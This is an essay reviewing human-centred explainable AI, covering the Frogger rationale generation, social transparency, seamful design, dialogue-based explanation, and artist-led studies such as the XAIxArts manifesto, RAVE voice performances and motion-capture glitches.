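Eleven of the sixteen participants said the explanations were meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the advice. But acceptance and confidence hardly changed. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people, who then relied on them instead of checking the plan. That is possible, but any extra text would reduce the share of time spent on the plan. Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a modest effect. The study also didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether participants should have accepted more of them.

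Participants had more trouble with the prototype's forecasts. Each forecast had a shaded band around it, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. When the researchers asked which day was most uncertain, participants often chose the day when the band was highest instead of widest, even though a note explained how to read it. Average confidence was 3.94 out of 7 with the band and 5.00 without it. Lower confidence can be a sensible response to an uncertain forecast, but many of these participants had misread the chart. One participant, when asked, wondered what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty.

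The interviews uncovered needs that a test of accuracy would have missed. Participants wanted the system to consider their colleagues' wishes, and one worried that the hospital might use the system's efficient plans to justify cutting staff. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how explanations affect decisions, because people cannot reliably report this effect. To measure it, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without an explanation, as they do in experiments on reliance.

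### From a talking frog to the people around the AI

Ehsan and Riedl developed their human-centred approach partly through a project on *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. They wanted an AI player to explain each move in plain English, as a person thinking aloud might, and called this rationale generation. People played the game and explained their moves. A neural network of a type used for translation learned from these examples to write a similar explanation for a given game state and move.

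In the first phase, 12 players explained 225 moves, and the researchers used these explanations to generate artificial training examples. When 53 people watched videos of three AI players with different styles of explanation, they were most satisfied with the network's. In the second phase, 60 players supplied more than 2,000 explanations, and the researchers trained two versions of the network, one with access only to the small area around the frog that the AI player used and one with access to the whole screen. For a move forward, the first version's explanation might be that the path was clear, and the second's that the frog had made sure a truck would not hit it.

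Participants generally preferred the more detailed explanations because these helped them form a stable picture of how the AI player behaved. But the whole-screen version could mention things the player had not considered. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their method sacrifices an accurate view of the player's decision-making for speed. This is the same conflict between faithfulness and intelligibility as in the study of fake reviews. A plausible but inaccurate reason could seriously harm someone refused a loan, though it does little harm in a game.

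The project also suggested that people with a technical background perceived the explanations differently from others. This led the researchers to ask who the human in human-centred XAI was, and they realised that this person seldom works alone. In one example, an engineer has to decide how much computing capacity a company should rent. Too little may crash the company's systems, and too much wastes money. An AI system recommends an amount and supports it with data on past use. The engineer may still hesitate, because colleagues depend on the decision and will hold the engineer responsible for it.

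Following Agre's critical technical practice, Ehsan and Riedl asked what the field had neglected by concentrating on models, then tried to design for it. They also questioned whether explanations should always encourage trust. For instance, if software decides which scans radiologists read first, a good explanation might sometimes make the radiologists doubt that order.

### Social transparency

In 2021, Ehsan, Riedl and three colleagues proposed social transparency as their main way to show users the people around an AI system. It is a record of who did what, when and why.

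*Explainable AI Reloaded* illustrates the idea with a salesman called Aziz, whose software recommends a price for a client. The software lists the main features behind its recommendation, such as sales targets, costs and what other clients paid. Aziz offers that price, and the client finds it too high and walks out.

In the version with social transparency, Aziz also sees how many colleagues received a recommendation and how many sold at the recommended price. More than 65% had rejected the recommendation. The histories of three colleagues' decisions appear below this summary. One is from Jess, a director, who sold at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts.

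Jess's position matters to Aziz because a director may be allowed to sell at a loss when a salesman is not. He can use the date of her entry to judge whether the pandemic still explains her decision, and her reason to check whether his own client is in similar trouble. The 65% figure alone is much less useful, because salespeople may reject high prices just to make selling easier.

Besides who, what, when and why, the record needs to include what happened afterwards. Aziz would want to know whether Jess's client came back the next year and paid full price. In the invented loan record, the loan officers' 12 overrides are informative mainly because 10 of the borrowers were repaying on time.

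The researchers explored the sales scenario with people who used AI at work in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare. According to *Explainable AI Reloaded*, the added context helped participants judge how far to trust the AI, gave them information they could use to challenge it, and supported better collective action in their organisations. This is good evidence that people at work want to know what their colleagues did, but weak evidence that knowing it would improve their decisions, because the participants were responding to an imagined sale.

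#### Evidence from real use

Ehsan's essay *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI: the journey so far* gives the main account of social transparency in use. A technology company had built an AI system to help security analysts find openings in its firewalls that people had forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, but the analysts hardly used it. The team's director assumed it needed better models and explanations, and hired Ehsan to improve them.

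Ehsan interviewed, surveyed and observed the people involved, and found that the analysts objected to how the company assigned responsibility. They would be blamed if the AI was wrong but had no proper way to challenge it, so they ignored it. They wanted to see what colleagues who faced the same risk had done with similar advice. Ehsan writes that engagement "shot through the roof" after the team added a version of social transparency.

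This example shows why fieldwork is valuable, since a better attribution chart would not have solved the analysts' problem. But it is weak evidence that social transparency works, because the account comes from one of the method's inventors and gives no figures. The analysts may also have become more interested because someone had finally asked for their views. Greater use is an improvement only if the analysts followed the right recommendations.

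Evidence from deployment is scarce for other kinds of explanation too. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a scheduling system with SHAP-based explanations that Shia and colleagues introduced for 156 nurses. Scheduling became faster and produced fewer errors, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But the time saved could have come from the automatic scheduling rather than the explanations, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to read explanations.

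#### Herding, privacy and surveillance

People who can see what their colleagues did may copy them, and a record that lists only their decisions doesn't show whether they did. Suppose three loan officers, each judging alone, are right about a disputed application 70% of the time, and approval and refusal are equally likely to be correct. If all three independently override the model, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. If the second and third officers only copied the first, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one officer.

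The lender could reduce this problem by having officers enter their own judgement before they open the record. Some designs already use this step to make people think before they see AI advice. The lender could also record which officers had seen earlier entries when they decided. Neither step would help if everybody shared a mistaken belief about borrowers.

The record can also expose private information. Jess's note shows that a client was short of money, and a loan officer might mention an applicant's divorce or illness when recording a reason. The lender could show the reasons to its officers and only totals to applicants, but applicants would then find it harder to tell whether the earlier cases resembled their own.

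A log of who overrode the AI also records how employees work, so managers could use it to find the officers who disagree with the model most often. Officers who feared this might follow bad advice or write reasons meant to please their managers, and the log would then mislead the colleagues it was supposed to help. Removing names would protect the officers but would also hide whether an entry came from a director or a trainee. Showing job titles instead of names and banning the use of the log in appraisals might be a reasonable compromise, if staff trusted the ban.

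Social transparency can therefore help people share responsibility, as it apparently did for the security analysts, or make it easier to blame individuals. The result depends on who controls the record, and the people whose decisions it contains should have a say in who that is.

### Seamful XAI

Ehsan, Riedl and others also proposed "seamful design", which shows users where a system is likely to fail. "Seams" are the gaps between what designers assumed and how people use a system. For example, developers may train a system on North American data, and a company may then use the system in South Asia. *Explainable AI Reloaded* compares seamful design to a map of the places in a home where the Wi-Fi does not reach. The map does not improve the signal, but people can use it to decide where to sit.

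Designers first imagine what could go wrong, then ask what they would have to do to cause it, which helps them find the gap responsible. Finally, they choose which gaps to show users and which to hide. For example, a lender might discover that its model's training data came almost entirely from people with regular salaries, and warn loan officers that scores for self-employed applicants are less reliable.

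In a design study with 43 people who used AI at work, researchers found that the process helped participants identify a system's blind spots and anticipate harm. This supports using the process to find problems, but does not show that users make fewer mistakes when warned. The choice of what to hide is also a weakness, because a lender could tell its officers that the system has a problem with self-employed applicants without telling those applicants.

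### Why opening a language model may not help its users

*Explainable AI Reloaded* extends the human-centred argument to language models through the story of Nadeem, a school-age relative of Ehsan's who wanted to use ChatGPT for homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of one of his own papers. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and the place of publication. It also added a cultural dimension to a framework that had only social and technical ones, and the addition was so plausible that Ehsan nearly missed it.

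Ehsan and Riedl argue that looking inside the model would not have helped Nadeem. He had no access to its internals, and he could not have used an account of what activates a particular artificial neuron to decide which parts of a summary to believe. They suggest asking the model a series of smaller questions whose answers the user can check more easily. Nadeem could ask who wrote the paper and compare the answer with the paper's first page. A wrong answer would be a reason to distrust the rest. They report that such questions have helped users in experiments judge when to trust a model's answer.

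The argument is convincing about what Nadeem should read, but research on models' internals could still be useful to him. A developer might use a probe, like the one that partly predicted a web-browsing model's invalid actions, to warn people about doubtful answers. Nadeem could benefit from the warning without understanding how it worked, just as drivers benefit from a fuel light. He would still need to know how often the warning was wrong.

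Dhar and colleagues offer a way to choose explanations for different people, with particular attention to systems that process text. Their who-what-how framework divides people into four groups:

| Group | Loan example | Main purpose | Suggested explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The lender's engineer | To find and fix faults | Attributions, circuits and sparse autoencoders |
| Validators | An auditor | To check fairness and compliance | Attributions, probes and counterfactuals |
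| Operators | A loan officer | To use the output in decisions | Counterfactuals, often with text or charts |
| Subjects | The applicant | To understand or contest a decision | Counterfactuals in plain language |

Unlike many studies of explanation, Dhar and colleagues' framework includes the applicant. They also warn that a polished written explanation of a loan refusal can make the lender seem more accountable than it is. But they have not tested their suggested pairings of audience and explanation on users, and some existing evidence counts against the pairings. They recommend numerical formats such as SHAP values for developers because developers have technical knowledge, yet the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied often misread SHAP charts. Designers can start from a person's job when choosing an explanation, but they still have to check whether that person understands it.

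### Explanation as a conversation

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that even human-centred researchers usually treat an explanation as something a system displays once. People now use many AI systems through conversation, where they can interrupt, ask again or return days later. Mathur and Desai therefore want researchers to study the whole exchange, including its timing, its tone and how the system responds when someone does not understand.

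In one of their scenarios, Margaret, a 72-year-old, uses an app to manage her medication. The app suggests that she discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, it replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91 and that her medication score was 61%. The answer is accurate but confuses her, and she doesn't mention it at her next appointment. A better system might have started with her tiredness, asked whether that made sense and then moved on to her blood pressure.

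In another scenario, a student called Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. The system does not detect that she is misreading which term to isolate first. A human tutor would probably ask her what she thought had gone wrong.

The scenarios are illustrations based on earlier research, and Mathur and Desai did not test a conversational system on users. In their third scenario, a travel assistant tells a user called David that it recommended family-friendly parks because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether those facts influenced the recommendation or whether the assistant came up with a suitable reason afterwards. A system that remembers more about him can give more convincing reasons, whether or not they are the real ones. In experiments, people relied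 more on AI with fluent explanations without becoming more accurate, which suggests a serious risk that such reasons will mislead users.

The refused loan applicant could still bring up the disputed phone bill in a conversation, which she cannot do with a chart. This could change her score only if the lender also gave someone the job of checking her claim and the authority to correct the record.

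## Artistic practice as a way to study explanation

Researchers usually start with a finished AI system and look for a way to explain it to its users. Some artists instead begin by making something with the system, and learn how it behaves from what goes right and wrong. Critics of technocentric explanation hope this work will lead to other kinds of explanation.

### Making as research

In practice-led research, the researcher investigates a question by making or performing a work. A musician might train a model on her own recordings, build an instrument to control it, and keep notes on what she tried, what she expected and what she heard. *Explainability-in-Action* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2025) compares this to Donald Schön's "reflection-in-action", in which skilled people think about their work while doing it.

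The researcher has to put into words what she learned, because the finished piece is not itself the finding. She may have found a technique, which other musicians can try. She may have noticed that the model behaves oddly under certain conditions, which others can recreate. Or she may describe what it was like to play the model, which others can only compare with their own experience. *Explainable AI through the Lens of Material Agency* (Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns, 2026) quotes a description of such research as producing knowledge about how practitioners do things rather than what they do.

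User studies normally aim for results that hold across a representative sample. Ford, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI for the Arts 3 (XAIxArts3)* that this aim suits artists badly, because each artist tends to work in an individual way. The researchers want methods that make more use of first-person accounts. Such accounts are good evidence of what one artist noticed but weaker evidence that she understood the model, since someone who has spent months on a piece has a motive to believe she learned something from it.

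### The XAIxArts workshops and their manifesto

The manifesto that describes explainable AI as predominantly technocentric came out of a series of workshops called XAIxArts. The first took place online in June 2023, at the Creativity and Cognition conference, with 26 participants and 14 accepted submissions. In the founding proposal, *Explainable AI for the Arts* (2023), Bryan-Kinns, Ford and colleagues already planned an edited book and an international network of researchers.

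The organisers of the second workshop, held in Chicago in June 2024, accepted 11 submissions. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues reported 39 participants, although Ford and colleagues later reported 29. The participants built a shared mind map of their thoughts about the works on show, then grouped these into themes. The authors drafted the manifesto over two days after the workshop and displayed it as a poster at the conference, where attendees stuck notes with comments on it. After more editing online, the authors published it at CHI 2025, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and named 15 co-creators.

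The manifesto has four themes, each with a list of demands:

| Theme | One of its demands |
|---|---|
| Empowerment, inclusion and fairness | Regularly audit AI art tools to make sure they are accessible and meet the needs of different users |
| Valuing artistic practice | Set up residencies for artists in AI research labs |
| Hacking and glitches | Hold regular hackathons where people experiment with explainable AI |
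| Openness | Support open access to datasets and models, and be open about where the data came from |

These demands are specific enough for an organisation to carry out, but most don't include a measure of success, so a lab could hold a hackathon every month without anyone understanding a model better.

The authors planned to write version 2.0 with the audience at CHI 2025. Participants would move between café tables every 10 to 20 minutes, discuss each theme and write on large sheets of paper. The authors hoped to publish the new text during the conference, but they do not seem to have done so. *Explainable AI for the Arts 4 (XAIxArts4)* (Zheng, Broad and colleagues, 2026), which proposed a fourth workshop, cites only the 2025 manifesto.

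The third workshop took place online in June 2025, and the ten submissions in *Proceedings of The Third International Workshop on eXplainable AI for the Arts* (Ford, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) range from furniture design to live dance. XAIxArts (2026) announced that the fourth, in London in July 2026, would focus on putting the ideas into practice. The organisers planned to list projects that nobody had yet attempted and to design an online archive of tools and artworks.

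### A voice model played with the body

In *Embodied Exploration of Latent Spaces and Explainable AI* (2024), Wilson, Schubert and colleagues describe a four-hour performance in Berlin in March 2023. They had trained a sound model called RAVE on the performers' voices. RAVE compresses sound into short lists of numbers and rebuilds sound from them. All the possible lists make up the model's latent space, where similar sounds lie close together. A musician can also enter numbers directly, which the model turns into new sounds.

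The performers did this by moving while wearing fabric sensors that registered how their clothes bent and stretched. Two programmers shaped the sound by writing code live. The performers repeated movements to explore what the artificial voice could do. They often wanted to link its sounds to their movements, especially when words or phrases became easier to make out.

They learned how the sound changed as they moved through the latent space, and roughly where babble turned into speech. An attribution score for one sound could show which numbers contributed most to it, but not what a performer would hear if she leaned a little further.

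Others would find this hard to confirm. Wilson and colleagues provide a video summary and their own reflections, but no test of what the performers had learned. The model is also partly random, so a performer who repeated a gesture and heard a different sound could not be sure whether the model, the fabric or her own body had varied. The team could have played sounds back to the performers and asked them to reproduce each one by moving.

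### A model trained on Chilean archives

Tecks, Peschlow and Vigliensoni (2024), in *Explainability Paths for Sustained Artistic Practice with AI*, also used RAVE but paid more attention to how it learns. They took about 35 hours of archive recordings from the Museum of Memory and Human Rights in Santiago, Chile, and sorted them into public recordings, music and home recordings. They expected small sets of familiar material to make a model's behaviour easier to anticipate.

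RAVE learns in two phases. It first learns to compress and rebuild sound, then to make the result sound more like the original recordings. Tecks and colleagues settled on five million training steps for the first phase with all three sets, and one to two million for the second. The second phase often improved the sound most, but running it too long could smooth away some of the sound's character and add noises that weren't in the recordings.

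An attribution score describes a finished model, so Tecks and colleagues could not have used one to anticipate this. Another musician can check the finding fairly easily, because RAVE is widely available and they give the number of steps. She could save copies of a model at several points in the second phase and ask listeners which sounds closest to the archive. Tecks and colleagues do not report such a listening test.

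To perform with the models, they used face-tracking software. They searched the eight-dimensional latent space for interesting sounds and used machine learning to link these to facial positions and movements. They describe this as defining the space instead of merely explaining it. A performer may be able to steer the model reliably just because she chose the links herself, even if she doesn't know what any of the eight dimensions represents.

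### Blank images and networks without data

*Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material* (2024) collects more disruptive experiments, in which artists have interfered with a model's inputs, its learned weights and its training. Terence Broad, an artist who co-wrote the manifesto, wrote the paper as a guide for hackers, in the older sense of people who playfully test the limits of a technology.

The artist Philipp Schmitt gave blank images to models designed to turn photographs into line drawings and back. At first the models returned blank images, but after he had fed the outputs back in many times, detailed patterns appeared. Because the original images were blank, the patterns must have come from the models, and an attribution map would have had nothing in those images to highlight.

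Mario Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or swapped the weights of trained networks, which exaggerated the flaws in the images they generated. Unlike the targeted ablations in mechanistic research, random damage shows how a network fails but not what each part does.

Broad's own work *(un)stable equilibrium* changes how the networks are trained. Normally, one network learns to generate images like those in a dataset, while a second tries to tell the generated images from the real ones. Broad replaced the dataset with another generator, so two generators learned to imitate each other without any training images. Any structure in their images must therefore come from the design of the networks, the training procedure and Broad's choices. Other programmers can repeat the experiment from a sufficiently detailed description. Data-free training is also the subject of his doctoral thesis, *Expanding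 the Generative Space* (Broad, 2024).

The guide's most striking example is harder to verify. Steph Maj Swanson used negative prompts, which tell an image model what to avoid. She asked for the opposite of Marlon Brando, then the opposite of some text that search had led to, and a character she called LOAB kept reappearing. Broad treats LOAB as a sign of hidden representations deep in these models. His account includes the prompts but not the model or the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell how unusual the character is. Someone could find out by running these and other nonsense prompts hundreds of times each and counting how often any one character returns.

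### Ghosts in motion capture

In *Artistic control over the glitch in AI-generated motion capture*, Knight, Johnston and Berry (2023) used AI to turn video of dancers into animated figures. When several cameras are used, the software needs the position of each one. When this information was wrong, the figure floated around the screen like a ghost, sometimes responding to a dancer's turn before drifting off again. The team liked the effect and began entering wrong camera data on purpose. The more wrong data they used, the more detached the figure became from the dancer.

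They changed one thing and watched the result, so this is good evidence of a cause. But it probably reveals more about the geometry of the cameras than about what the model had learned.

Another glitch was more informative about the model. When performers swung from ceiling slings, the figure moved wildly, then snapped back into place once a performer was on the ground. Knight and colleagues examined the training data and found no one in slings or anything similar. An attribution map might have highlighted the performer or the slings, but it could not have shown that the data lacked such examples.

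Anyone with the same software could film a dancer in slings and again on the floor to see whether the glitch returns. Confirming its cause would be harder, because the slings may also have hidden parts of the body from the camera. Researchers could add footage of slings to the training data and see whether the glitch disappears.

Other dancers have also welcomed such errors. *Embodying the Glitch* (Wallace and Martin, 2022) reports that dancers repeatedly responded well to a model that sometimes generated impossible movements, although the researchers might have expected dancers to be its harshest critics.

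### Work that other artists can repeat

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier come closest to the standards of a computational experiment. They built a free plug-in that lets artists choose a layer of an image model and alter its activity, for example by rotating it, while the model generates a picture. Their sample portraits come with the model's name, the prompt, the random seed and the other settings, so other artists can try to reproduce them. By altering one layer at a time, artists can get a sense of what each layer contributes, which an attribution to words in the prompt would not show. They could also draw the wrong conclusion from a few portraits, since a layer may behave differently with other subjects.

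Zheng and colleagues made a similar effort in music. Their public toolkit, Latent Terrain, arranges the sounds of a model like RAVE on a flat surface that a musician can explore with a stylus. They added tutorials and worked examples, and four artists or teams used it for their own projects, including a virtual gallery about the sounds of Beijing's traditional courtyard houses. The technique evidently works for people other than its inventors, but sharing the software does not show whether those people also understood the model in the same way.

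### The objection from authorship

Cheshta Arora and Debarun Sarkar think the whole project is misguided. Their *On the Injunction of XAIxArt* (2023) traces the demand for explanation to systems that make predictions about people. They see the demand as ethical, based on the idea that whoever makes a decision affecting someone's life owes that person an explanation. It is unclear why anyone would be owed an explanation for an artwork, or whether it would cover the technique, AI in general or the work itself.

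They compare explanation to a curator's note on a gallery wall. The note justifies the work's place in the gallery, which raises its value, but also implies that the work cannot stand on its own. They think people who want AI art explained are insecure about whether art still belongs to humans, and nostalgic for old ideas of authorship and human control.

Their alternative is "sense-making", in which meaning arises as people, AI and artworks affect one another. For example, an AI could write the curator's notes and make mistakes that suggest connections nobody had intended. The notes would become part of the artwork. The designers of the imaginary music interface think explanations arise in a similar way.

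Arora and Sarkar present their diagnosis as a provocation and do not support it with evidence from artists. The diagnosis is also more convincing about artworks than about the models behind them. Knight and colleagues wanted to know how to produce the ghost again, not to give the audience a note on what it meant. Questions about human authors are also not always nostalgic. An illustrator who asks whether a company trained its model on her drawings needs a true answer, not an inventive mistake. Sense-making may be a good way to experience AI art, but it provides no way to test an artist's claim to have discovered something about a model.

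### A small group with untested demands

The first three workshops had 85 participants in total, some of whom probably came more than once. People chose to apply, and the organisers selected submissions partly for their relevance to the workshops' themes. Artists who reject AI are therefore probably missing, even though Abuzuraiq and Pasquier note that many artists refuse to use these models because developers trained them on other artists' work without credit. Eight of the manifesto's nine authors also helped to organise the 2026 workshop. People from this group were involved in the voice performance, the Chilean archive project and the hacker's guide, so most of these examples come from people already committed to the idea.

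Whether a small group can support a claim depends on the claim. One team is enough to discover that a motion-capture model fails on slings, because the model would fail whoever held the camera. But 15 co-creators cannot speak for all artists about what artists need, let alone for the marginalised groups the manifesto is meant to empower. The manifesto seems to acknowledge this limit, since it asks readers to consult underrepresented communities and invites anyone to amend the text.

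They also cite no trials showing that residencies, hackathons or open datasets make AI easier to understand. They can fairly reply that a manifesto is a call to act, and that someone has to carry out its demands before anyone can test them. In their 2026 proposal, Zheng, Broad and colleagues rightly ask, but do not answer, which evaluation methods could capture creative success beyond accuracy and productivity while still allowing comparison between studies.

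A good first trial would test one of the artists' own requests. Knight and colleagues want developers to publish examples of their models' failures and explain the reasons in plain language. Researchers could give these explained examples to half of a group of animators and ask the whole group to produce a certain kind of glitch. They could then compare how many animators in each half succeeded, how many found the result useful for their own work, and how many could predict what the model would do with new footage.

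### Glitches and "underlying mechanisms"

The manifesto promises that by embracing glitches, "we will reveal AI's underlying mechanisms". This is awkward in a text that criticises mechanistic explanation, but artists who work with AI have long had this aim. *Experiential AI* (Hemment, Aylett and colleagues, 2019) proposed that artists and scientists make the mechanisms of algorithms "vividly apparent". The organisers of the 2026 workshop also see opportunities to borrow from mechanistic interpretability.

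In *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026) asked 14 creative practitioners, most of them new to image generators, to use Stable Diffusion to illustrate a sound recording and a news story. The story was about a man in his 40s who visited national parks with his grandmother, who was in her 90s. The model often left the man out or made him look as old as his grandmother. Participants who gave fewer details got a more stereotyped grandmother, with white hair, glasses and a cane. Some gave up their original idea and worked with whatever the model produced.

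Dutoit and Caramiaux suggest adapting LIME and SHAP, which critics associate with technocentric research, to show artists which words in the prompt the model ignored. They add that artists would need another method to identify details the model added, and propose automatic captions that could be compared with the prompt.

The manifesto can be defended as an objection to the dominance of mechanistic explanation, not to all knowledge of mechanisms. An engineer wants to know why a glitch happens in order to remove it, while a choreographer may want to know in order to make it worse. Both could use the same facts about the model, but the choreographer would judge the explanation by what it let her create. This is a reasonable defence of the projects, but it fits less well with the hope expressed in the manifesto of valuing artistic practice "over" mechanistic explanations, because seeing a glitch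 rarely reveals its cause. Knight and colleagues understood what happened with the slings only after they had examined the training data.

### Beyond the studio

An artist can understand a model very well without learning anything about how companies or armies use it. *Disclosure and Dissolution* (Matthews, 2026) makes this criticism from within the XAIxArts community. A clearer interface for musicians does not help people under surveillance or in war zones where militaries use AI to select targets. Matthews wants artists to ask who owns such systems, who profits from them and who has no say in their design.

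Matthews's own work, *The Climate Chaos Cruise*, is a performance that takes place partly in an app, which calculates an inequality score for each participant. Those with enough privilege board the ship as passengers, and the others become crew, who have to keep it running while the passengers enjoy the trip. Participants experience the algorithm's effects on them without receiving an explanation of it.

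The crew are in much the same position as the refused loan applicant, because a score sorted both into the worse group. Being put to work in this way might make people ask who designed the score and who benefits from it, questions that an attribution chart does not prompt. Matthews does not report what participants took from the experience, so it is not known whether they asked these questions. A real applicant would also still need to find out why her lender refused her.
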